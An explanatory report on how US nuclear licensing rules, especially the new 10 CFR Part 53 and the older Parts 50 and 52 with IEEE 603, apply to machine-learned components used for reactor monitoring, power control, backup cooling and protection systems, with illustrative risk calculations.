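# Licensing AI control and monitoring in nuclear reactors under 10 CFR Part 53

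## What is Part 53, and where could AI sit in a reactor?

Part 53 is a set of federal regulations under which a company can apply to build and run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It took effect on 29 April 2026, but applicants may still use either of two older sets of rules, Parts 50 and 52. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) administers all three. The older rules prescribe many features of a plant, whereas Part 53 mostly sets safety outcomes and leaves the applicant to show, largely through an analysis of risk, that a design achieves them. This difference could matter for artificial intelligence, because software whose behaviour comes from training on data (a "learned component") fits poorly into rules written for software in which an engineer specified every step of the logic.

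### Licences, and the reactors behind the older rules

The NRC licenses civilian reactors and the people who operate their controls. A construction permit allows a company to build a plant, and an operating licence allows it to run one. Under Part 50, which dates from 1956, a company obtains them in two steps. Part 52 added a one-step process in 1989, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). That process mainly provides a combined licence, which is a construction permit and an operating licence in one document, with conditions. Part 53 offers both processes. It also offers approvals for a site alone, a standard design, and reactors that a factory builds and ships, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

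The choice between one-step and two-step licensing probably matters more for a learned component than for a pump. A company with a construction permit can settle many details of its control system while it builds, but one that wants a combined licence has to describe far more of the system at the start, before the plant has produced any data to train on.

The large plants running in the United States today are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Parts 50 and 52 were developed around these plants, and many of their requirements concern what can go wrong with water at high pressure. Someone designing a reactor cooled by helium or molten salt has to seek and justify an exemption from each requirement that makes no sense for the design. Containment, for example, is typically one massive leak-tight building around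 a light-water reactor, while some newer designs rely on several barriers, starting with a coating on each particle of fuel. Part 53 accepts these barriers as "functional containment", which the NRC's *Part 53* overview defines as a barrier or set of barriers that effectively limits the movement of radioactive material into the environment.

### How the rule came about

In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which became law in January 2019, Congress directed the NRC to complete a new framework by the end of 2027. NRC staff had already been giving priority to methods of this kind since 2017, including those from the Licensing Modernization Project. In that project, utilities, with support from the Department of Energy, developed a risk-based way to choose which accidents to analyze and to classify equipment. Part 53 takes most of its structure from this work.

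The early drafts contained two frameworks. One centred on risk analysis. The other largely copied the approach of Parts 50 and 52 in technology-neutral language, and the Commission, the appointees who head the NRC, rejected it. The NRC's proposed rule of October 2024, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, describes this history. The public sent 152 submissions, in which the NRC (2026) counted 915 separate comments. Some parties had called earlier versions unusable, and NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the final text dealt with many of their complaints, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Officials pointed to changes including fuller language on alternative ways of assessing risk. An applicant may now use a probabilistic risk assessment, other systematic risk evaluations, or a mixture.

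The final rule appeared on 30 March 2026, 21 months ahead of the deadline. Two weeks later, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) fixed some drafting errors, including missing minus signs in five exponents in the explanatory preamble. Without the minus sign, a frequency of once in a hundred years appeared as a hundred times a year. Part 53 may soon no longer be the newest option, because the NRC has also proposed a wholesale revision of its other reactor rules under a 2025 executive order.

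### What a reactor has to keep doing

Engineers usually describe reactor safety as three jobs. The first is to control the chain reaction, which most reactors do with rods that absorb neutrons. The second is to remove heat, which must continue after shutdown because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. In a large reactor, this decay produces roughly 6 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown, and days later it can still produce enough heat to damage fuel that has lost its cooling. The third is to contain the radioactive material.

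eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), the online text of the regulation, makes limiting the release of radioactive material the "primary safety function". Controlling the reaction and removing heat are among the additional functions that support it, and each applicant has to identify which ones its design needs. So if a small reactor can lose its pumps and still contain its radioactive material, safety depends less on the pumps and the software that runs them.

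### Two ways to reason about an accident

Suppose a plant's main cooling pumps stop. The protection system should then shut the reactor down, and a backup cooling system should start. A probabilistic risk analyst draws this as an event tree, which starts from the first fault and splits wherever a system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is an event sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the first fault multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

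The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The pumps stop once every ten years (0.1 per plant-year), shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands, and backup cooling fails once in 100.

| Reactor shuts down? | Backup cooling starts? | Frequency per plant-year | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.099 | Anticipated |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001 | Unlikely |
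| No | Either | 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 | Very unlikely |

The regulation defines the three categories in words. An anticipated sequence, for instance, is one expected to occur at least once in the life of the plant. The corresponding frequencies come from the Licensing Modernization Project. In the NRC's proposal, anticipated sequences occur at least once in 100 years, unlikely ones between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and very unlikely ones between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years.

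If a learned component decides when to start the backup cooling and gets this wrong one time in five, the middle row rises to 0.02 per plant-year, or once in 50 years, and the sequence moves from "unlikely" to "anticipated". The applicant would then have to show that the plant can handle the sequence as an expected event. The classification depends on the 0.01 or the 0.2 being right. It also depends on each number reflecting the failures earlier in the row, because a fault that prevents the shutdown may disable the cooling too.

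A deterministic analyst of the same plant instead picks an accident, such as the loss of the pumps, makes pessimistic assumptions, and calculates whether people nearby stay safe, regardless of how often the accident happens. Under Part 53, the calculated dose must not exceed 25 rem (250 millisieverts) for a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area during any two-hour period after the release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the low-population zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The analyst may count only on safety-related equipment, which is the strictest class, and on certain human actions. If the designer has not put the backup cooling in that class, the analyst cannot count on it, even though it works 99 times in 100. Something else has to carry the heat away, perhaps air that circulates naturally around the reactor vessel.

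Part 53 requires both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. The applicant analyzes design-basis accidents deterministically and uses the risk analysis to help assess other event sequences. With deterministic analysis, engineers can put great effort into an accident that will almost never happen. The NRC gives a similar reason for dropping the older "single failure criterion", which deals with the loss of a component without weighing how much that component matters to risk. A probabilistic analysis is only as good as its list of event sequences and its failure data. Engineers have decades of records for pumps and valves, but may have very little data for a learned component.

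### Four places for a learned component

The event tree helps sort the possible uses of AI in a reactor, because a mistake in each use enters the tree at a different point.

**Advisory monitoring and fault diagnosis.** A model reads vibration, temperature and other sensor data and warns the staff that a bearing is wearing out or that a sensor has drifted. It moves nothing itself. A wrong answer reaches the reactor only through people, for example when a technician skips an inspection because the model reported a healthy pump. Of the four uses this is the one regulators have studied most concretely. Researchers from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked with NRC staff on a trial safety analysis of machine-learned condition monitoring, according to the agendas on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page. They presented it in September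 2025 and went through a draft report in March 2026. AI-enabled plant monitoring also appears among the developments that the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page names as reshaping the industry. (Since an executive order of September 2026 the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in its publications. The technology it refers to is the same.)

**Routine power control.** The model itself adjusts control rods, coolant flow or the turbine to hold the plant at a set power or move it to a new one. A poor controller does harm mainly by making the first fault, at the root of the tree, more frequent, which raises the frequency in every row of the table. Part 53 gives this use a commercial motive because it allows load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand on the grid. Morgan Lewis notes that load following requires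 some protection, control or operator measure that can immediately refuse a demand that might challenge safe operation. A learned controller could operate behind such a barrier. Interest in this use dates back to at least 2021, when X-energy, a reactor company, spoke at an NRC workshop about control with a model that combines physics and data. Idaho National Laboratory gave a talk in 2025 on the autonomous operation of advanced reactors, and the *Me, Myself, and AI* session at the NRC's 2026 conference covered AI in remote and autonomous operations.

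**Backup and mitigation functions** act after something has gone wrong, for example by starting a standby pump, choosing which valves to open, or picking one of two routes for the heat. In the example, this is the second branch of the tree. An AI component in this role would be idle most of the time and then have to act in conditions the plant has rarely or never been in, so nearly all of its training data would have to come from simulation.

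The **protection system** shuts the reactor down and is the first branch of the tree. Conventional versions compare a few measurements with fixed limits and take a vote among redundant channels. A learned replacement might catch trouble earlier or cause fewer needless shutdowns. But the conventional system is already very simple and very reliable, and a single failure to act when needed is worse here than in any other position.

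There is little public evidence of actual use in 2026, and even less for the uses further down this list. The companies on the NRC's workshop programmes mostly describe AI that supports work at the plant rather than operating the reactor. Westinghouse described AI for arranging fuel in the core and for visual inspection, Constellation for engineering paperwork, and Exelon, some years earlier, for sorting its internal problem reports. Monitoring and autonomous operation appear as research topics. No title on the agendas from June 2021 to March 2026 mentions a learned protection system or a learned backup safety function. Titles are a rough guide to what plants use, but a serious proposal to let a trained model decide when to shut down a reactor would probably have appeared among them.

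A component's position in the reactor is separate from its autonomy. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan classifies uses by level of autonomy, meaning how the work is divided between people and the machine. A component can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A fully autonomous controller that is only allowed to trim power by 1 per cent can be harmless, while a purely advisory model can mislead an operator during an accident. High autonomy also creates problems for guidance written without AI in mind. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives the example of rules for keeping control rooms habitable, with clean air and low radiation. If no one needs to be in the room, the rules could be changed to focus on protecting the equipment.

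### Three labels, three different promises

The NRC describes Part 53 as technology-inclusive, risk-informed and performance-based. These three terms mean quite different things for AI.

*Technology-inclusive* refers to reactors. NEIMA defines a technology-inclusive framework as one whose methods are "flexible and practicable for application to a variety of reactor technologies". That flexibility benefits a sodium-cooled reactor with conventional controls but not a water-cooled reactor with a learned controller, because the term does not cover software.

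*Performance-based* means that the rule sets the required result and the applicant proposes how to achieve it. This leaves room for a learned component, since a rule about results need not specify how the control logic works. When a rule prescribes a design, following it does much to show that the design is acceptable. Under Part 53, the applicant must instead demonstrate through analysis, testing, prototypes, operating experience or some combination that each required design feature meets its criteria over the full range of conditions in which it must work during the plant's life. For this reason, Orrick expects the new flexibility to come with a heavier analytical burden.

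*Risk-informed* means that how strictly the NRC regulates a piece of equipment depends on how much it contributes to risk. This is the most useful of the three for AI, at least for low-risk uses. A diagnostic model whose failure barely changes the event tree could qualify for ordinary commercial treatment, but a shutdown system could not. Part 53 also requires defence in depth. For events other than design-basis accidents, the eCFR text forbids exclusive reliance on any single engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", so even a very low failure probability would not exempt a learned component from this rule.

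There was little doubt before Part 53 that the NRC's rules permitted AI. In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing its existing regulations and more than 500 of its guidance documents, and in October 2024 it reported that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though more guidance would help in some areas. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, the NRC official who has presented that work, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough." He said the difficulty was verifying that a model is explainable and interpretable enough to meet their standards.

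## What do the older rules demand of digital and learned control systems?

Parts 50 and 52 contain no rules written for artificial intelligence. But Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that any learned component would run on a digital computer, so it would have to meet the requirements that already apply to a plant's instrumentation and control. Engineers wrote the most important of these requirements with relays and analogue circuits in mind.

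The older rules are more of an obstacle for some kinds of component than for others. A *fixed network* is trained before installation and never changes afterwards, so the same inputs always produce the same output. A *continually learning network* keeps adjusting itself to plant data while in service. An *advisory tool*, such as a fault-diagnosis model, may contain either kind of network.

### The general design criteria

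Appendix A to Part 50 lists 55 general design criteria, which date from 1971. CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the current text as of August 2026. That text sets minimum requirements only for water-cooled plants similar to ones that already have construction permits, and it offers guidance for other reactors. Even a water-cooled design can depart from some criteria if the applicant identifies and justifies the departures.

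Criterion 1 requires quality standards that match the importance of each function, and records kept for the life of the plant. It covers everything "important to safety", which the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.153 explains is a wider group than safety-related equipment. An advisory tool can therefore fall under it, though the burden would be light. A network in a protection system would face a heavy burden, which applicants usually meet by citing a recognized engineering standard. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that existing AI standards do not readily fill the gaps in the NRC's guidance. The applicant would therefore have to build much of the case from scratch, and the records for a continually learning network would have to cover every update.

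Two other criteria mostly concern what operators can see and do. Criterion 13 requires instruments that cover normal operation, expected disturbances and, as appropriate, accidents. An advisory tool that reads those instruments does not change them. But if a "virtual sensor", which infers a quantity from other measurements, replaces a real instrument, its developer has to show that it works in accidents for which there may be no plant data. Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can run the plant and keep it safe in an accident. Muhlheim and colleagues add that operators need a diverse means of seeing the essential readings, so a model's estimate should not be their only view of the reactor.

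The criteria for the protection system are stricter. Criterion 20 requires the system to start the necessary equipment automatically, so a tool that only advises an operator cannot fill that role. The criterion does not specify how the system should detect a problem, so a neural network is in principle as acceptable as a comparison with a fixed limit.

Criterion 21 requires high reliability and the ability to test each channel while the reactor is running. Suppose four channels each run a copy of a fixed network. A technician takes one channel out of service, feeds it recorded signals and compares its output with the output stored at installation. A fixed network should pass easily, but the test shows only that the network has not changed. On a conventional channel that trips at a pressure limit, the technician raises a simulated pressure and checks that the channel trips at the right pressure,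 which provides most of the evidence needed that it will do its job. A network that combines 40 measurements has no single trip value to check. The problem is worse for a network that keeps learning, because each update makes the last test out of date.

Under Criterion 22, events such as earthquakes, maintenance and accidents must not disable the redundant channels together, unless the applicant shows the effects to be acceptable "on some other defined basis". Designers must also use diversity "to the extent practical". Copies of a fixed network on separate computers in separate rooms are physically independent, but an accident unlike anything in the training data could cause the same error in all of them at once. Channels that continue to learn could diverge if each learned from its own sensors, or acquire the same error if they shared data.

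Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state under conditions such as disconnection, loss of power or extreme heat. Either kind of network can do this if losing its signal releases the control rods. The criterion's examples do not cover a more worrying failure, in which a network keeps running and gives a confident wrong answer. The Southwest Research Institute, which reviewed the rules for the NRC, concluded that fail-safe design for AI must include detecting inputs very different from the training data, detecting anomalous outputs and stopping errors from spreading, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A network could satisfy Criterion 23 as written without any of these safeguards.

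Criterion 24 requires protection and control systems to be separate enough that if any single control component fails, or any single protection component that both systems share, what remains still meets all the requirements for a protection system. A single neural network therefore cannot both run the plant and decide when to shut it down, unless a complete protection system backs it up. Advisory tools can meet this requirement more easily because they can read the protection system's sensors through a link that only carries data out of that system.

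Muhlheim and colleagues describe an event at Browns Ferry Unit 2 in Alabama in May 1996 that shows the value of this separation. Plant staff saved new parameters in the software that controlled the feedwater. Unknown to them, saving made part of the software restart, and for a few seconds it signaled the feedwater pumps to run at zero speed. The water level fell, and the protection system shut the reactor down from full power. Staff had changed the parameters of this conventional software once, whereas a continually learning controller changes its own all the time.

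Criterion 25 also requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. A learned controller that moves several groups of rods together can move them wrongly in more combinations than a conventional controller can. The simplest solution is probably to use separate hardware to limit how far and how fast the controller can move anything, then analyze the worst command the hardware would allow. Whether the network is fixed or still learning matters much less with these limits in place.

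Finally, Criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" that the protection and reactivity control systems will work when an expected disturbance occurs, but it doesn't define that probability numerically. A learned component could meet the requirement, but its developer would have to show convincingly that it would very rarely fail.

### Section 50.55a(h) and IEEE 603

The criteria leave much of the engineering open. 10 CFR 50.55a(h) specifies part of it by making standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) binding. Every application filed since 13 May 1999 for a construction permit, operating licence, combined licence or design approval under Parts 50 and 52 has had to meet IEEE 603-1991 and its 1995 correction sheet. Plants with older permits can instead use earlier standards or, for the oldest, their original licensing basis.

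IEEE 603 covers "safety systems", meaning those that must work during and after a design-basis event to protect the reactor's coolant boundary, shut the reactor down or limit a release. An advisory tool normally falls outside this definition, as does a routine power controller if its failure cannot prevent a safety system from working.

The best-known requirement in the standard is the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work after any one component fails. Designers usually meet it with redundancy. For example, four channels measure the same pressure, and the reactor shuts down if any two send a shutdown signal, so a single failed channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one. Replacing the four channels with one network that reads all the sensors would violate the criterion, however good the network is. Using four networks on four separate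 computers would comply, at least for hardware failures.

As an exception to the criterion, an applicant may use a probabilistic assessment to show that certain failures are not credible and so need no further consideration. IEEE (1995) issued the correction sheet partly to change "probable" to "probabilistic" in three places. The exception was presumably meant for things like a pipe or a cable with a long record of very rare failure, which a new network lacks.

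The NRC gives more detail in its guidance on computers in safety systems. Regulatory Guide 1.152 endorses a companion IEEE standard, 7-4.3.2, and other guides cover software requirements, testing, verification and version control. The guidance describes methods that the NRC staff accept, but it is not law, and an applicant may propose other methods. Most fixed networks should meet one common demand, a predictable response time, because they carry out the same calculations for every input. But they lack simplicity, which Muhlheim and colleagues count among the basic principles of nuclear control systems. Continually learning networks are also hard to reconcile with another of those principles, control of access, because access is usually restricted to prevent unreviewed changes.

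Opinions differ on whether the software guides suit AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute found them as adequate for AI as for other software, though perhaps in need of additions. Muhlheim and colleagues, however, report that in aviation the standards body SAE International found gaps in tracing requirements through a learned system and in verifying data sets. These findings may be compatible, because a guide can reasonably require developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, even though the developer of a neural network may be unable to do so. No particular group of weights in the network corresponds to "shut down if coolant flow falls too low".

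The institute identified potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond and preferred new guidance. Dennis listed both starting a new rulemaking and changing nothing among the four options the group liked least. Dennis also noted that without new guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

### What the text rules out

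The demands fall into two groups, prohibitions and requirements for evidence. The difference matters for Part 53 because a new rule can remove a prohibition but cannot by itself supply missing evidence.

| Component | Ruled out | Allowed but hard to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | Serving all protection channels as one unit; running the plant and protecting it with no separate system behind | Extremely reliable operation; sound behaviour outside the training data; independence between copies |
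| Continually learning network | The same arrangements | All of the above, plus tests and records that stay valid after each update |
| Advisory tool | Acting as the automatic protection system | That wrong advice cannot compromise a safety function |

Everything in the middle column concerns how a designer arranges the system, and the same prohibitions apply to conventional electronics. No provision bans a component because it learned from data, and none expressly bans learning in service, though a continually learning protection system seems very unlikely to satisfy Criterion 21. The regulations come closest to excluding machine learning itself in calculations that support the safety case, where the Southwest Research Institute found that they call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness, the resistance of metal to cracking.

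Advisory tools have the clearest path and some precedent. Dennis cites two earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning, both for online sensor monitoring, as a guide to modern uses. Muhlheim and colleagues expected AI to start in roles of this kind, and found in 2023 that all its uses at nuclear plants were unrelated to safety functions.

### Software that fails everywhere at once

Redundancy protects a plant against a part that wears out, but not against a mistake present in every copy. Since 1971, Appendix A has listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters not yet settled.

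From 1993, Commission policy required applicants to assume that a software error could disable a digital safety system in all its channels, and to check whether the plant would still withstand each event in its safety analysis. If the error would defeat a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup, unlikely to contain the same error, to perform that function or a suitable substitute. The backup did not have to be safety-related, as long as its quality was good enough.

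A learned protection system could, in principle, satisfy this policy easily. The designer would keep a conventional system that trips at fixed limits and let the network act earlier when it predicted a problem. The conventional system has different logic and no training data, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. A second network would be a much weaker backup, because two networks trained on the same simulator may well share its errors. But a plant that keeps the full conventional system saves nothing on equipment, so better performance would be the only reason to add the network.

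In August 2022, NRC staff proposed more options for addressing common-cause failures in SECY-22-0076, and the Commission approved them in 2023. Applicants may now use risk-informed methods to assess a common-cause failure, and may rely on measures other than diversity to prevent it or limit its effects. The staff's review guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, now in its ninth revision, implements this policy. It concerns "latent design defects", a term that fits trained networks fairly well because a network's error at some rare combination of temperatures and flows is present from installation but has no effect until the plant reaches that combination.

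According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), the policy gives an applicant two main arguments: that the failure would have minor consequences, or that it is very unlikely. Neither is enough alone, since reviewers must weigh risk with other factors and consider each source of failure case by case. For a learned component, the argument from consequences is far more promising, because the argument from likelihood depends on a probability that no one yet has a good way to establish. A small reactor that cools itself by natural circulation may come to no harm even if every copy of the network is wrong, and its designer can show this with physics.

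The same NRC document proposes replacing IEEE 603-1991 with the 2018 edition, which adds a clause on common-cause failure. The NRC would make only the clause's first sentence binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The rest of the clause would serve as guidance. The NRC published a further notice on the proposal in January 2026, and the 1991 edition still appears to be binding in December 2026.

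### How prescriptive are the older rules?

The older rules already allow some use of risk, so the contrast people often draw between a "risk-informed" Part 53 and "prescriptive" older rules is too strong. The probabilistic exception in IEEE 603 and the 2023 policy allow risk arguments even for the protection system itself, and applicants for a combined licence under Part 52 have to describe a probabilistic risk assessment. Several other provisions let an applicant or a licensed plant use risk more broadly.

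Section 50.69 allows a plant to sort its equipment by risk as well as by the traditional classes. Safety-related equipment that matters little to risk can be exempt from some special treatment, while other equipment that matters a great deal gets more. A learned component in a minor role could benefit, but the relief is limited. The NRC staff's draft of the amended section lists the requirements that a plant may replace, and the only parts of IEEE 603 on the list are Clauses 5.3 and 5.4, which cover the quality and qualification of components. The list omits the single-failure criterion and the rules on independence. A low-risk network in a safety system could therefore need less paperwork, but its designer would still have to provide the same redundant channels.

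Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a licensee making a risk-informed change to a plant's licensing basis must still comply with the regulations or request an exemption, keep the plant's defence in depth and safety margins, and monitor the results. Any increase in risk must be small. The main measure is core damage frequency, meaning how often the reactor's fuel is expected to suffer severe damage. An increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small. Increases of up to one in 100,000 can be acceptable if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000. A similar, stricter scale applies to large early releases of radioactive material.

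Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and that a tenth of this comes from sequences that begin with a loss of feedwater. A learned feedwater controller makes such losses 20 per cent more frequent. The increase is

0.2 × 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

which counts as very small. A plant could make this argument today, without Part 53. The weak point is the 20 per cent, which someone has to justify, and the calculation also assumes that the controller does nothing to make the later stages of the accident worse. The measure itself suits some new designs badly, too. A reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt has no solid core to damage.

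An applicant can also ask to set a requirement aside. Under 50.55a(z), the NRC can authorize an alternative to IEEE 603 if the alternative provides acceptable quality and safety, or if compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* confirms that this option already applies to paragraph (h). For most other requirements, an applicant can seek an exemption under 50.12 by showing, among other things, that the exemption poses no undue risk and that special circumstances exist. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

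The older rules differ from Part 53 mainly in where an applicant starts. Under Parts 50 and 52, all the requirements apply by default, and the applicant uses risk to argue for relief from each one separately. This takes time, and the outcome is uncertain. A company with an unusual reactor and a learned controller might need several such arguments, while an existing plant that wants a diagnostic tool may need none.

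These provisions all appear to remain in force in December 2026. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would loosen several of them, for example by allowing departures from the general design criteria without exemptions, but Nieh expected the Commission to take up a final version only around the end of the year or early in 2027. The first major change to the reactor rules under the 2025 executive order became final in October 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). It lets applicants use analyses and test data from the reactor demonstration programmes of the Departments of Energy and War. Because it amends both Part 50 and Part 53, a developer who had tested a learned controller on a demonstration reactor could submit the results to the NRC under either part.

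## What does Part 53 require of a learned component?

The safety criteria and design requirements in Part 53 contain nothing specific to machine learning. The NRC chose not to prescribe technologies. When one commenter asked it to require "digital twins" (computer models that follow a plant using live data) for keeping risk assessments up to date, the NRC replied that prescribing a particular tool would conflict with a performance-based rule. The requirements for a learned component therefore depend on its job in the plant. The applicant starts with the radiation doses that people nearby might receive, works out which equipment keeps those doses low, and puts each piece into one of three classes.

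This section uses a hypothetical small reactor to illustrate the steps. The reactor has three ways to remove heat after shutdown: a main cooling loop, a backup loop with its own pump, and air that rises through ducts around the reactor vessel. A neural network controls when the backup loop starts and how much coolant flows through it. The company trained the network before installation and does not change it afterwards.

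### Safety criteria, functions and events

Section 53.210 limits the dose from a design-basis accident to 25 rem at the exclusion-area boundary and at the edge of the low-population zone. Two commenters wanted lower limits, of 10 and 5 rem. The NRC kept 25 rem, explaining that the figure is used in design to identify the equipment a plant needs and does not mean such a dose is acceptable.

If losing all three cooling systems in the invented plant would expose a person at the boundary to 40 rem, at least one of the three must be good enough to rely on in the accident analysis.

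Section 53.220 covers all other licensing-basis events and contains no dose limit. According to eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the applicant must show that equipment, staff and programmes are capable and reliable enough to deal with these events, and that the plant has defence in depth. The applicant must also calculate "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives for them that the NRC finds acceptable.

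Section 53.230 requires the applicant to identify safety functions, and the relevant one in the example is heat removal. The designer must also decide how to divide each function among people, automation and passive features.

Under Section 53.240, the applicant then selects events that cover suitable combinations of equipment malfunctions, human errors and hazards inside and outside the plant. A conventional pump controller can malfunction in fairly few ways, such as failing to start the pump or stopping it too soon. A learned controller might also start the pump late, set the flow too low, or send in cold coolant when nothing is wrong, which speeds up the chain reaction in many reactors. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives guidance on finding the faults that start an accident and the sequences that follow, but the applicant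 has to find out how its own network can fail.

In its replies to commenters, the NRC rejected two ways of shortening the list of events. One commenter had read a frequency of one in 10,000 years as a cut-off below which an applicant could ignore an event. The NRC answered that this was only an example of where "unlikely" events end, and that its example for "very unlikely" events extends down to five in 10 million years. Another commenter wanted to leave out operating states such as low power and shutdown. The NRC refused because analyses of large light-water reactors have shown that these states can carry more risk than full power. This is a difficulty for a learned controller because most of its operating data would come from full power, where a plant spends most of its life.

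### Risk analysis, with or without a PRA

Section 53.450 requires a risk analysis, which the applicant uses to help choose the events, classify the equipment and judge the defence in depth. The NRC's proposed rule would have required a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and many commenters objected. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a non-profit that promotes advanced reactors, asked for a broader "risk evaluation" requirement instead. It argued that this would fit the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which called for alternatives to PRA. The final text, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026), allows a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" (SREs) or a combination, used together with other generally accepted ways of evaluating engineered systems.

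Part 53 does not define an SRE. William Reckley, a nuclear consultant, suggests what the term could include. Reckley (2026), in *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations*, draws on an international standard for risk assessment that covers, among others, these techniques:

- In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers go through the components one by one and ask how each could fail and what would follow.
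- In a *hazard and operability study*, a team takes a quantity such as coolant flow and asks what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none.
- A *layers of protection analysis* examines the independent barriers between a fault and the harm it could do.
- A *bow-tie analysis* is a diagram with an event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers marked along each line.

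None of these techniques has to start from a failure probability, so they look attractive for a learned component with no failure record. They work best when even the worst command is harmless. If a team can show that the vessel stays cool at any flow the network could command, it doesn't need to know how often the network is wrong. The techniques help much less when the plant depends on correct output from the network. Section 53.460 still requires confidence that important equipment will perform as reliably as the analysis assumes, and an analyst who counts the network as a barrier has assumed some level of reliability, even without stating a number.

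The NRC also limited how simple the analysis can be. An early draft of Part 53 would have let a plant go without a PRA if even a worst-case accident could do little harm. Reckley gives the proposed threshold as 2.5 rem off site over the first year. That option belonged to the second framework, which the Commission rejected. Under the final rule, an applicant can use worst-case calculations for particular quantities, such as the dose off site, but not as the whole risk analysis, because according to the NRC they do not show which equipment matters most or which event sequences are significant. So even if the company could show that its plant survives the worst-case accident, it would still have to examine what the learned controller does in other accidents.

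One commenter argued that new reactors have too little operating experience for a PRA to be useful. The NRC replied that not knowing what can malfunction, how often and with what consequences would be a fundamental problem under any licensing framework. That reply seems right, and it applies equally to a new kind of controller.

### The frequency-consequence method

The best-known method for carrying out these steps is NEI 18-04, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published in 2019 as a product of the Licensing Modernization Project. In Regulatory Guide 1.233, the NRC endorsed it as one acceptable method for non-light-water reactors. Applicants can use it under Part 53 but may propose another.

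The analyst first uses a PRA to estimate how often each event sequence occurs and what dose it would give a person at the boundary. Each sequence then becomes a point on a graph of frequency against dose. A target line crosses the graph, and the more frequent a sequence is, the smaller the dose the line allows. At a frequency of one in 10,000 years, for example, it allows 25 rem. The frequency also puts the sequence into one of three bands:

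| Part 53 category | Name in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | Anticipated operational occurrence | More than 1 in 100 |
| Unlikely | Design-basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Very unlikely | Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million |

Under NEI 18-04, the analyst derives a design-basis *accident* from a design-basis *event* by analyzing the event again on the assumption that only safety-related equipment works.

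Suppose that the invented plant loses its main loop once in ten years, that the air ducts fail to remove enough heat on one demand in 500, and that the backup loop fails on one demand in ten, mostly because of the network. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all three systems with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

which is very unlikely. Without the backup loop, the frequency would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, in the "unlikely" band. A dose of 40 rem lies below the target line at the lower frequency and above it at the higher one. The company therefore needs the learned controller to meet the target, even though it fails one time in ten.

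The method does not show that the one-in-ten figure is correct. If the loop failed on more than half of its demands, the sequence would move back into the "unlikely" band. But the company has a fairly large margin for error, which it would not have if it needed the controller to work 9,999 times in 10,000.

### Defence in depth

Section 53.250 requires the applicant to compensate for uncertainty in the analysis with independent layers of protection. The uncertainties include gaps in knowledge, the limits of models, and the reliability of equipment and people. A learned component adds to at least two of these uncertainties, so a plant that depends on such a component will probably need more protection from its other layers.

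Paragraph (c) bans relying exclusively on a single feature, human action or programme for events other than design-basis accidents. The ban applies however low the estimated risk is, so it is a deterministic rule inside the risk-informed half of Part 53.

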